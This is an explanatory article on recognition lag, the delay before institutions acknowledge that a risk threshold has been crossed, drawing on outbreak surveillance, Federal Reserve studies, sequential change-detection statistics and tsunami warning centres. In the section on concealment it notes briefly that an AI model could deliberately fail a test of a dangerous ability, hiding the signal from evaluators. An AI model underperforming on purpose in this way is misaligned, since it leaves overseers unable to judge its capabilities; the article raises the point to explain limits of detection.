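# Recognition lag: how long institutions take to acknowledge that a risk threshold has been crossed

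## What recognition lag is and how to measure it

Recognition lag is the time between a danger crossing a risk threshold and the responsible institution formally acknowledging that it has. A risk threshold is the level of danger beyond which people expect the institution to acknowledge the danger or act. People may set it in advance or agree on it afterwards. The danger might be an epidemic, a restless volcano, a recession, or an AI system with an ability its developer did not expect. In each case, the aim is to find out how long the institution took to acknowledge the danger and where the delays occurred.

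A hypothetical outbreak illustrates the parts of recognition lag. Suppose a country's health rules treat five linked cases of a fever in one district as an outbreak. On 1 March a fifth person in a town there falls ill, which crosses the threshold, though nobody knows it yet. On 7 March a nurse at the town's clinic notices that the cases look alike and writes this in the register. On 9 March her note reaches the national health institute, the only body with the authority to declare an outbreak. The institute's staff order tests, argue about the results, and on 13 March formally conclude that the district has an outbreak. They tell the public on 16 March.

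| Stage | Runs from | Runs to | In the river town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | The crossing of the threshold | The first recorded evidence of it | 1 to 7 March, 6 days |
| Reporting lag | The first recorded evidence | Its arrival at the body with authority to acknowledge the danger | 7 to 9 March, 2 days |
| Decision lag | That arrival | Formal acknowledgement | 9 to 13 March, 4 days |
| **Recognition lag** | **The crossing** | **Formal acknowledgement** | **1 to 13 March, 12 days** |
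| Disclosure lag | Internal acknowledgement | The day regulators, affected people or the public learn of it | 13 to 16 March, 3 days |

Disclosure lag comes on top of the twelve days. It exists only where the acknowledgement is at first internal.

Splitting the total into stages is useful because one stage can get slower even as the total improves. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) found that the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 days in 2019, while the median time to notify the authorities rose from 1 day to 4.

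### Where the term comes from

Economists began dividing up delay in this way in debates over how governments should respond to booms and slumps. Milton Friedman (1948), in *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, split the delay in any such response into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He argued for automatic arrangements, under which tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise by themselves in a slump. These have no recognition lag because no official has to notice the slump. Officials using their own judgment could in principle have a negative recognition lag, if accurate forecasts let them see the need before it arose. Friedman thought the record of forecasters ruled this out in practice and presumed that discretionary action would usually come later than automatic reactions, though he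 admitted that much of this was conjecture.

Later writers renamed the parts of this delay. In a 1963 study of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), John Kareken and Robert Solow grouped recognition and decision as the "inside lag" and gave separate names to the delays that follow action. For government spending and taxes, textbooks such as Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective* list a recognition lag, a legislative lag while a bill passes, and an implementation lag while the money reaches projects.

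Economists use the term "decision lag" differently. Their decision lag starts once officials have recognised the need to act and ends when they act. In the river town, the decision lag came before recognition, when the institute's staff had the evidence but had not yet committed themselves. The meanings differ because recognition here is a formal act with a date, whereas economists mostly treated it as a state of mind.

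### Recognising a danger and acting on it

Actions are easy to date, but they can be an unreliable guide to when an institution recognized a problem. Two early studies of the Federal Reserve inferred what central bankers believed from changes in policy, though they measured policy differently, and their results disagreed widely. Kareken and Solow put the recognition lag at about 8.5 months when the economy had peaked and begun to decline. Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer found a negative lag on two of three such occasions.

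In *The Recognition Pattern of the Federal Open Market Committee*, Hinshaw (1968) used the minutes of the committee, which sets US monetary policy, to estimate how likely its members seemed to think a turn in the economy was, on a scale from 0 to 100. A second reader scored the same passages independently. More than a third of the two readers' scores were identical, and nearly all the rest differed by five points or less. The scores are still subjective, but they do not depend on what the committee did.

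They also show that the committee recognised troughs sooner than peaks, even though it changed policy sooner after peaks. The chapter *The FOMC's Recognition Pattern and Policy Decisions* explains that at peaks the committee first eased credit when it was on average about 45 per cent certain, but after troughs it made no major move to tighten until it was 95 per cent certain. Sometimes it acted for another reason. In June 1953, a month before a peak, it eased credit mainly because it feared disorder in the government bond market, so a study that dated recognition by action would count this as foresight.

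Action can also lag behind recognition. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. According to Fernandez de Cordoba Farini's *Preparedness efforts for health threats*, most countries outside Asia ignored the warning for up to six weeks. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI regulation, also distinguishes failures of detection from failures of action. On detection, it warns that AI systems might cross dangerous thresholds before anyone with authority recognises it.

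A short recognition lag is not proof of a good outcome. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* reports that in 2018 Uganda detected and notified outbreaks faster than WHO's African region as a whole, yet its outbreaks lasted longer. Differences in how the studies defined the end of an outbreak may explain this, but the link between faster recognition and better outcomes is still largely an assumption.

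### What makes the lag hard to measure

Public health has the most systematic figures. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, studied 347 outbreaks and found medians of 20 days from the start of an outbreak to its discovery, 32 to the first public communication and 49 to verification by WHO. The newer 7-1-7 scheme sets targets of seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the early response. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 events in five countries and found medians of 6 days to detection and 0 to notification. These two intervals closely match detection lag and reporting lag, but the third measures the response, so the scheme does not time the decision to acknowledge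 an outbreak.

Measurements of recognition lag are less certain than they look, partly because the date of the crossing often becomes clear only in hindsight and can change with later judgment. *The Recognition Patterns of Business Analysts* (Fels, 1968) notes that the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, has often done so long after the event. The American recession of 1948–49 had two low points, in July and October 1949, because strikes interrupted the recovery. Hinshaw's *The FOMC's Recognition Pattern* recounts that the Federal Open Market Committee recognised the turn one month before the official date of October. Based on the same minutes, recognition came two months late if measured from July, when the committee's members believed the turn had come.

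A threshold can also be too vague to have a crossing date. Liberia's health institute avoids this problem for the diseases it monitors. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) reports that one suspected case of mpox triggers an alert, as do five of acute bloody diarrhoea. Few new dangers have such a rule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary raises the question of what evidence of strategic behaviour or something like agency in an AI system would compel regulators to pay attention, but offers no agreed answer. When people set the threshold only after a disaster, they already know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.

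The end of the lag can be just as hard to date. Hinshaw found that recognition was gradual and that a single number could mislead, so he measured both the lag until the committee thought a turn more likely than not and the lag until it was virtually certain. For the peak of November 1948, these were three and seven months. A formal declaration gives a clearer end date but doesn't show how long officials had privately believed what they declared.

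Incomplete records also make recognition lag hard to measure. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 health events in Thailand and found every necessary date for only 58% of them. Response dates were missing most often, and staff had to search several documents and telephone local teams to fill gaps. Even complete records can be open to interpretation. During the SARS outbreak in China, a report marked top secret went to the health bureau on 27 January 2003, and for three days no official with permission to open it was available. That delay counts as either reporting lag or decision lag, depending on whether a report is considered received when it is delivered or when it is opened.

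A more serious problem is that unrecognised dangers are missing from the data. Kluberg and colleagues drew all their outbreaks from WHO's published reports and could use only those with a known start date. This excludes an outbreak that died out in a remote district without WHO learning of it, even though its recognition lag never ended. The published medians therefore probably understate how long recognition takes. The bias is worst for recent events, because a danger that crossed its threshold a month ago can appear in the data only if recognition took less than a month.

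Studies that begin from disasters have the opposite problem, because they leave out alarms that an institution rightly withheld. In 1947 American inflation paused, and many business analysts thought a recession had started. The Federal Reserve's committee correctly judged the pause temporary. A study of real recessions alone would leave out this correct judgement and favour an institution that raised the alarm at every sign of weakness. Hinshaw therefore also scored all the other months from 1947 to 1960. Twice in those years the committee came close to recognising a peak that never happened, and its certainty reached 40 per cent in February 1952.

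### Which start date to use

Where a threshold existed in advance, the lag should start on the day the danger first met it, even if the evidence for that day turned up later. The 7-1-7 rules show how to set that date for different kinds of event. For a disease always present in an area, the lag starts when cases rise above the usual level by a preset amount. For a disease new to the area, it starts when the first linked patient develops symptoms. For anything else, such as a chemical poisoning, it starts when the event first meets the country's reporting criteria.

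If the exact day of the crossing is unknown, the lag is a range. The crossing happened between the last day the danger was demonstrably below the threshold and the first day it was demonstrably above it. In the river town, if a survey found four cases on 27 February and records showed six by 3 March, the crossing would fall between those dates, and the recognition lag would be 10 to 14 days in a non-leap year.

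Failing that, the analyst has to start from the first recorded evidence. This measures only the reporting lag plus the decision lag, so the analyst should label the result as a minimum for the whole lag. For the river town, that minimum is six days. The method makes institutions that keep poor records look faster than they are. If the nurse had written nothing until 11 March and the institute had still reached its conclusion on the 13th, the measured lag would have shrunk to two days, even though the fever would have spread for just as long. Comparisons between institutions are therefore fair only under the same start rule. It also helps to write down the grounds for each date, as Ugandan reviewers did on the 7-1-7 form in *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*.

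### Why the same lag costs more when a danger grows fast

Suppose a danger doubles in size every *d* days. A lag of *L* days contains *L/d* doublings, so by the time of recognition the danger has grown by a factor of

2^(*L/d*).

The institute's lag in the river town was 12 days, but the number of cases by the end of that lag depends on how fast the fever spreads. If cases double every 3 days, the five cases at the threshold become 80 after four doublings. If cases double every 30 days, they grow by a factor of about 1.3, to six or seven.

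Growth during each stage multiplies the growth from the stages before it. With a doubling time of 3 days, the outbreak grows fourfold during the detection lag, by a further factor of 1.6 during the reporting lag and by a further 2.5 during the decision lag, for a total factor of 16. Saving a day in any stage cuts the number of cases at recognition by about 21% when cases double every 3 days and by about 2% when they double every 30. Misdating the crossing by three days throws off the estimated growth by a factor of two in the fast outbreak and by 7% in the slow one.

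Covid-19 is an example of a risk that grows quickly. When WHO's emergency committee first met, on 23 January 2020, there were 557 reported cases. A week later, China alone had confirmed 7,711. These counts imply a doubling time of just under two days, but the virus was spreading more slowly than that because some of the rise came from testing catching up with existing infections.

The formula holds only while growth is exponential, and epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune. Some dangers, such as tsunamis, do not grow exponentially at all between crossing the threshold and causing harm. For these, delay shortens lead time, the time between a warning and the harm. If a tsunami will reach the coast in 20 minutes and the warning takes 12, people have 8 minutes to reach high ground.

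## Why a careful institution may wait before raising an alarm

Early signs of danger usually have harmless explanations too. A cluster of fevers may be the start of an epidemic or a bad week for seasonal flu. An institution that declares an emergency at the first sign will often be wrong, but waiting for certainty would make it late. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes this as a trade-off between the losses from delay and from false alarms. An institution that has numbers for both can work out how long it should wait, though some recognition lag will remain even when everyone does their job well.

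### Weighing the cost of a warning against the loss it prevents

The simplest rule compares the cost of acting with the cost of not acting. Let *C* be the cost of protective action, *L* the loss that the action would prevent if the harm came, and *p* the probability of harm given the evidence so far. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

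*p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose moving a campsite off a flood plain costs $5,000 and would save $100,000 of equipment if the river flooded. The organisers should move once the chance of a flood exceeds 5%. If they move every time the chance is just above 5%, about 19 moves in 20 will be unnecessary. The rule is still sound because twenty moves cost no more than one flood, so a false alarm is not evidence that the warning was a mistake.

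*Predictability and economic value* traces this cost-loss rule to work by Ångström in 1922 and names two of its limits. Users must be able to quantify the consequences, and they must care only about their long-run average expense. A town that a single flood would bankrupt has good reason to act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. For such users, the spread of possible losses matters as well as the average. Stephenson derived formulas for both in 2025.

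The rule also doesn't specify whose costs and losses count. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) extended it to any number of warning levels in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*. Their method lists the loss for every combination of warning and outcome, then picks the warning with the lowest expected loss. They tried it on winter rainfall in Devon, England, and compared it with a tool that forecasters at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, use as a first guess. The Met Office tool issued fewer high-level warnings than the rule they had built for a typical member of the public. The tool has no explicit table of losses, so nobody can check which trade-off it makes, and they found that many other warning systems lack one too. A forecaster who fears losing credibility has different losses from a householder who fears a flood, so the forecaster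 may rationally wait past the point at which the householder would want to know.

### What a second test is worth

To use the rule, an institution needs a value for *p*. Suppose that 1% of fever clusters are real outbreaks, and that a test catches 90% of the real ones but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 clusters, 100 are outbreaks, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless clusters. Only 90 of the 585 flagged clusters are outbreaks, so the probability of an outbreak after one positive result is about 15%. People who overlook how rare outbreaks are would guess a much higher number, an error called the base-rate fallacy, which Matthews (2025) discusses.

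The calculation is quicker with odds. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the danger is real divided by its chance if it is not. Here the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.90/0.05, or 18. One positive result raises the odds to 18 to 99, and a second, independent positive raises them to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%.

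A body that acts at a 10% probability of an outbreak warns after the first positive result, while one that requires 50% waits for the second. This wait is part of its decision lag because the first evidence has already arrived. If the tests are a week apart and cases double every three days, the outbreak grows about fivefold during the wait. The same body waits longer when the danger is rarer. If only one cluster in 1,000 is an outbreak, two positives raise the probability to just 24%, and a third is needed to pass 50%.

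An institution that can test again may do better to wait than to act on the first positive, an option the cost-loss rule leaves out because it compares acting now with never acting. Suppose acting costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, so that the threshold is 10%. Acting after the first positive costs 10. An institution that waits for a second positive will act 18% of the time, at an average cost of 1.8, and miss a real outbreak 1.5% of the time, at an average cost of 1.5. Waiting therefore costs about 3.3 plus whatever damage the delay allows. It is cheaper than acting immediately unless acting one test later lets through nearly half of the loss that prompt action would have prevented. That is unlikely for a slow-moving danger, but if a tsunami is 20 minutes from the coast, a wait of a few minutes could easily be too long.

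### Adding up the evidence

In the 1940s Abraham Wald worked out when to stop testing. His sequential test starts from two error rates that the institution chooses: *α*, the chance of raising an alarm when there is no danger, and *β*, the chance of giving the all-clear when there is one. Each new reading *x* then contributes

log [*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)],

where *f*₁(*x*) is the probability of that reading if the danger is present, *f*₀(*x*) is its probability if the danger is absent, and log is the natural logarithm. The institution keeps a running total of these contributions. It raises the alarm when the total reaches roughly log [(1 − *β*)/*α*], gives the all-clear when it falls to roughly log [*β*/(1 − *α*)], and otherwise takes another reading.

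In the fever example, a positive result adds 2.9 to the total and a negative one subtracts 2.25. With both error rates at 1%, the limits are 4.6 and −4.6, so two positives in a row raise the alarm and three negatives in a row give the all-clear. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount, that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer readings on average, whether or not the danger is real. An institution that keeps testing while its total lies between the limits could decide sooner on average only by accepting more errors.

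Wald's test assumes that the danger was either there from the first reading or is not there at all. Monitoring is different, because the danger may begin after years of calm. Those calm years would push the running total far below zero, and a new danger would have to make up all that ground before anyone noticed it. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM procedure, in which the total never drops below zero:

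*W*ₙ = max {0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log [*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)]}, with *W*₀ = 0.

Here *x*ₙ is the *n*th reading and *W*ₙ is the total after it. The alarm sounds when *W*ₙ reaches a fixed threshold *b*. Suppose daily readings normally follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the danger would raise their average by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely readings scatter. Each day's contribution to the total is then the reading, in standard deviations, minus 0.5.

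| Day | Reading | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.9 |

A small change may not produce any single reading that is remarkable alone. Walter Shewhart's control chart, an older method, raises an alarm only when a single reading falls outside set limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that the chart can be unacceptably slow to pick up small changes because it ignores everything before the latest reading.

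### How long detection has to take

In 1971 Lorden proved that there is a limit to how fast any such procedure can be. Let *γ* (gamma) be the average number of readings between false alarms when nothing is wrong. Let *I* be the information in each reading, defined as the average contribution to the running total once the danger is present. When false alarms are rare, the expected delay in the worst case is at least about

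log *γ* / *I*.

The worst case is a change that begins when the running total is at zero. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to the moment a language model starts making things up, gives the intuition: keeping false alarms as rare as one in *γ* readings requires gathering log *γ* units of evidence before raising an alarm, and each reading supplies *I* units on average. Lorden also showed that CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, by Lorden's measure of delay, no procedure beats CUSUM at any false-alarm rate.

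If daily readings follow a bell curve and their average shifts by *μ* standard deviations, the information gained per day, *I*, is *μ*²/2. A shift of one standard deviation therefore gives 0.5 units of information a day. If the institution accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days, the delay is ln(1,000)/0.5, or about 14 days. If it accepts only one per 10,000 days, the delay is about 18 days. Halving the shift cuts the daily information to a quarter, so the 14-day delay becomes about 55 days.

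These figures are approximations. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, computed the delays numerically:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average days between false alarms | Delay by the formula | Computed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 days | 10 days |
| 1 | 10,000 | 18 days | 15 days |
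| 0.5 | 1,000 | 55 days | 31 days |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 74 days | 49 days |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,382 days | 243 days |

The formula overstates the delay, mainly because its threshold of log *γ* is stricter than necessary. For a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per 1,000 days, the formula uses a threshold of 6.9, but about 5.1 is enough. The formula is much better at predicting how much delay extra caution adds. For the same shift, it predicts that making false alarms ten times rarer adds 4.6 days, and the computed increase is also 4.6 days.

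Clearer signals therefore save more time than a greater tolerance for false alarms. If an institution watching for a one-deviation shift let its false alarms rise from one every 1,000 days to one every 100, or three to four a year, it would save about four days by the computed figures. Turning a half-deviation signal into a one-deviation signal would save 20 days with no extra false alarms. Four independent monitoring stations, each showing the half-deviation shift, would do that, because their information adds up. Frequent readings help for the same reason. If readings were weekly instead of daily, with false alarms still at one per 1,000 days, the delay given by the formula would rise from 14 days to about 70.

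Very faint signals are an exception. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, accepting one false alarm per 100 days instead of one per 1,000 cuts the computed delay from 243 days to 56. But the alarm sounds after an average of 56 days if the danger is real and 100 if it is not, so it is only weak evidence of danger. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a series with a shift of this size. The change is invisible in the plot, and their detection procedure took about 500 readings to find it.

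All these delays count each lost day equally, but in a growing epidemic each lost day does more harm than the last. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a variant by H. Vincent Poor for cases where the harm from delay multiplies by a factor *β* with each reading (unrelated to Wald's error rate). The variant adds log *β* to the running total at each reading. If cases double every three days, that is 0.23 a day, nearly half of what a real shift of one standard deviation contributes. The institution still sets the threshold to keep false alarms at its chosen rate, but a run of weak signs now counts for more.

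### When the danger is new or someone is hiding it

To use the formula, an institution must know what readings look like both with and without the danger. Records from calm periods usually show what they look like without it, but nobody knows what they look like with a danger that has never occurred. The institution can instead test for many possible changes at once and use whichever fits the data best, but this takes more evidence. Halme and Koivunen give a bound in which log *γ* grows by (*K*/2) log log *γ*, where *K* is the number of unknown quantities that describe the change. At one false alarm per 1,000 readings, each unknown adds about one unit of evidence to the original 6.9, so seven unknowns roughly double the delay. A new technology may not even have a calm period to compare against. The starting probability, which was 1% in the fever example, would then be a guess, and two careful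 institutions with different guesses could reach opposite decisions from the same test result.

Readings also have to be independent, or the institution must know how they depend on each other. If both fever tests use the same contaminated chemical, a harmless cluster that tests positive on the first might have a 50% chance of testing positive on the second. The second positive would then raise the probability of an outbreak to only 25%, not 77%. Known dependence is less of a problem. In simulations where each reading depended on the one before, *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) found that CUSUM still beat its main rival at every setting. The danger is in treating five reports that repeat one source as five pieces of evidence.

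Many dangers also build up gradually, while the formula assumes one sharp change. If the shift grows by 0.02 standard deviations a day, even a detector designed for that rate of growth needs about 47 days to accumulate 6.9 units of evidence, and by then the shift is almost a full standard deviation. Most of the evidence comes in the last two weeks, so an observer looking back will see a long run of early signs that were too weak to act on at the time. Brief dangers can be missed, because a signal that lasts a week will often be gone before a procedure with an average delay of ten days has responded.

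Concealment does the most damage. CUSUM already protects against bad timing. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Lorden's worst case is the delay an adversary could cause by watching the readings and choosing when the change begins. That adversary cannot alter the readings, but a government can by undercounting its cases, and an AI model can by deliberately failing a test of a dangerous ability. Hiding half of the shift makes the formula's delay four times as long, and hiding nine-tenths makes it a hundred times as long. If the readings look the same with and without the danger, *I* is zero and waiting longer will not reveal the danger.

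The argument for waiting depends on the next reading being informative. If it will not be, the institution has to find evidence outside the control of whoever is hiding the risk, such as an unannounced inspection, or decide based on its current estimate of the probability that the threshold has been crossed.

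## How tsunami centres issue warnings within minutes

A tsunami can reach the nearest coast within minutes of the earthquake that causes it, so warning centres usually issue a warning based on the earthquake alone, then correct it as sea-level measurements come in. Their speed is unusually easy to measure because the danger begins when the seabed moves, and seismologists can time that movement to the second.

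NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, runs two of these centres. The National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska covers the mainland coasts of the United States and Canada. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issues alerts for Hawaii and the US island territories. It also sends threat messages to other Pacific countries, whose authorities decide whether to alert the public. For those countries, the reporting lag includes the time a message takes to arrive from Hawaii, and the decision lag starts when it arrives.

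### From the first seismic wave to the public alert

Centres use the earthquake as a proxy because seismic waves travel 10 to 50 times faster than the tsunami, according to the National Research Council's *Tsunami Detection and Forecasting* (2011). A sea-level sensor can detect a tsunami only once the wave reaches it. That usually takes between five minutes and two hours, depending on how far away the nearest instrument is, according to NOAA's *Tsunami Warning Centers*. Earthquakes also cause most tsunamis, and seismic stations are plentiful. However, most earthquakes produce no measurable tsunami, and a few produce a much larger one than their magnitude suggests.

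Software first locates the earthquake by comparing when its waves reach different stations. This takes a few minutes and is accurate to about 30 km. The same data give the depth, which matters because earthquakes deeper than about 60 km generally pose no tsunami threat.

Magnitude is harder to estimate because a giant earthquake may still be under way when the centre has to decide. The fault that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami took nearly eight minutes to break. The National Research Council explains that early seismic waves do not show how much of a fault will break, so a magnitude calculated before the break ends will be too low. The Pacific centre starts with a quick method called Mwp, which gives an estimate within ten minutes. A better method, W-phase, also shows how the fault moved, but it takes 20 to 30 minutes.

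Staff apply preset criteria to the first magnitude estimate, so they do not have to debate whether the evidence is strong enough to send a message. For many years, when a Pacific earthquake measured 7.6 to 7.8, the centre warned every coast within 1,000 km. At 7.9 or above, it issued a warning for all coasts within three hours' wave travel time and a watch for those within six. By 2016 it was sending a threat message for any Pacific earthquake of 7.1 or more. For shallow earthquakes nearby or offshore, the United States of America's *National Report* gives thresholds of 6.9 for Hawaii and 7.0 for Alaska and the west coast.

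NOAA's scientists typically send the first message for US and Canadian coasts within five minutes of an earthquake. Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and American Samoa have fewer instruments nearby, so their first warning takes about ten minutes and confirmation of a wave can take up to an hour. The message may put a coast under a watch while staff assess the threat, an advisory for waves of one to three feet, or a warning for higher waves that could flood the land.

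Staff then check for a tsunami using coastal gauges and a network of deep-ocean pressure sensors called DART. In December 2024 the Alaska centre issued a warning within five minutes of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off northern California, then cancelled it about an hour later when nearby gauges showed no dangerous waves. The fault had moved mostly sideways, which displaces little water.

A correction can also come too early. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Chile in 2010, the government withdrew its tsunami warning before the largest waves came ashore. The National Research Council attributes this partly to confusion over the earthquake's starting point, which lay near the coast even though the fault broke far out to sea.

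### How the Pacific centre cut its delay from an hour to six minutes

In *Compilation and Analysis of Two Decades Worth of Tsunami Bulletins* (2017), Sardina, McCreery and Fryer, all staff at the Pacific centre, measured how quickly it sent its first bulletin after an earthquake. They searched aviation, weather and telecommunications archives and found first bulletins for 647 earthquakes between 1998 and April 2016. They compared the time of each bulletin with that of the earthquake, and the centre's first magnitude with a more reliable figure that seismologists calculated later.

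In 1998 the centre took up to an hour and 14 minutes to send a bulletin. By 2015 the median time was six minutes, and in early 2016 it was 6 minutes 44 seconds. The centre's magnitude estimates did not become less accurate as it got faster, and their median error over the whole period was 0.2 units.

That small median hides a pattern that matters for warnings. The centre tended to overestimate earthquakes below about magnitude 7.5 and underestimate those above it. Of the 57 earthquakes of magnitude 7.6 or more, 39 came out too low. The figures for four of the largest show how far off the first estimate could be:

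| Earthquake | Centre's first message | First magnitude | Later magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumatra, 2004 | 11 min 10 s | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Chile, 2010 | 11 min 44 s | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Japan, 2011 | 8 min 37 s | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Sumatra, 2012 | 8 min 36 s | 8.7 | 8.6 |

An error of 1.3 units, as in 2004, means that the earthquake released about 90 times as much energy as the first estimate implied.

Sardina and colleagues credit much of the gain in speed to Mwp. Most delays of more than 15 minutes occurred before 2003, when the centre was not yet using the method routinely. They also credit faster computers and internet links, a seismic network that grew to more than 600 stations, and a change in attitude. After reviewing their past performance, the centre's scientists became more willing to treat preliminary figures as good enough to send.

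These changes overlapped, and Sardina and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributed. Their records from before 2003 are also incomplete. They say that the centre has always issued a warning when one was needed, but this cannot be checked with their data, because the database includes only earthquakes for which the centre issued a bulletin.

### Where warnings have failed

In the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 227,000 people, the critical delay came after detection. The Pacific centre sent a message to other observatories 11 minutes after the earthquake off Sumatra and an information bulletin to Pacific countries at 15 minutes. In a second bulletin, at 65 minutes, it raised its estimate of the magnitude from 8.0 to 8.5. But the people in danger lived around the Indian Ocean, which had no warning system and no agencies designated to receive a bulletin and order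 an evacuation. The centre's staff in Hawaii tried to reach emergency managers in the region, and some East African countries received useful warnings through the US State Department.

Sardina and colleagues argue that the first magnitude estimate of 8.0, though too low, would have been enough under the Pacific rules to put Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar and Sri Lanka under a warning within 11 to 15 minutes. Not everyone on the nearest coasts would have had time to escape. The argument is otherwise persuasive, because in 2012 the centre used the same rules to issue a watch for the whole Indian Ocean in under nine minutes. By then the region had a system to receive it. The centre cancelled the watch after 4 hours 10 minutes, once gauges had confirmed that the 2012 earthquake had raised only small waves.

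Japan's 2011 tsunami warning was fast but based on too low a magnitude. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) initially put the magnitude at 7.9, and the Pacific centre used that figure in its own first bulletin. It was high enough to place every immediately threatened coast under a warning, but the size of the expected wave also depends on magnitude. Sumy, McBride and colleagues explain in *Long-Term Ocean Observing Coupled with Community Engagement Improves Tsunami Early Warning* that JMA relied mainly on earthquake data at the time, which sometimes led it to underestimate the height of a tsunami. The Pacific centre did not raise its magnitude to 8.8 until 57 minutes after the earthquake. More than 18,000 people died, even though monitoring systems had responded within minutes, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and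 mass evacuations in Pacific*. It is unclear how many of them a better forecast would have saved.

In January 2022, Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai, an undersea volcano in Tonga, erupted and sent a tsunami across the Pacific without the clear seismic signal that the warning criteria require. The Washington State Tsunami Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026) reports that some alerts came late or lacked detail. The Alaska centre's software could not issue a bulletin without an earthquake magnitude, so the first one listed a magnitude of 1.0. Officials who received it were unsure what had caused the tsunami or how to respond. The DART buoys nearest the volcano could have measured the tsunami directly, but they were offline. The National Research Council had pointed out in 2011 that warnings of tsunamis without a clear seismic signal would probably depend on water-level gauges.

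### Kamchatka, July 2025

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025 was the largest since the 2011 earthquake in Japan. *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* and *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, two sets of slides by the Pacific centre's director, McCreery, give the centre's message times. The times below for Kamchatka come from a Russian timeline, *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*, and those for Japan come from The Japan Times. The National Tsunami Warning Center recorded the change in California. The buoy reading comes from *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), a draft assessment by UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission.

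| Time after the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 min | Russia declares a tsunami alarm for Kamchatka |
| 10 min | Pacific centre estimates magnitude 8.0, sends a threat message for Russia and Japan and puts Hawaii on watch |
| 12 min | Japan issues an advisory |
| 13 min | Russia's alarm has reached all its recipients |
| 35 min | Nearest DART buoy records a peak of 0.85 m |
| 37 min | First waves recorded on the Kamchatka coast, 3 to 4 m high |
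| 52 min | Pacific centre raises the magnitude to 8.7 and issues its first wave forecast, for the north-west Pacific |
| 75 min | Japan upgrades its advisory to a warning |
| 78 min | Pacific centre upgrades Hawaii's watch to a warning |
| 4 h 2 min | Alaska centre upgrades part of northern California from an advisory to a warning |
| 5 h 45 min | Waves reach Hawaii, where they peak at 1.74 m |
| 19 h 34 min | Pacific centre cancels Hawaii's last alert |

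Officials issued the Kamchatka alarm before measuring the wave, about 32 minutes before the first recorded waves. If they had waited for the buoy reading to peak, the lead time would have been about two minutes, making the alert almost useless. Hawaii had time to wait for confirmation. Officials upgraded its watch to a warning more than an hour after issuing it, when buoy readings had confirmed a major tsunami, and the waves were still nearly four and a half hours away.

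The first alarms also went out despite large errors in the estimated magnitude and depth. Russian staff initially put the magnitude at 7.0. According to Chebrov's *The Kamchatka Earthquake of 2025, M8.8*, seismometers across the region had gone off the scale, and staff had to rely on instruments designed for strong shaking. They still declared an unconditional alarm for the whole coast. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) gave the depth as 74 km, about twice the later figure of 35 km. By the 60 km rule of thumb, an earthquake that deep would have posed little danger.

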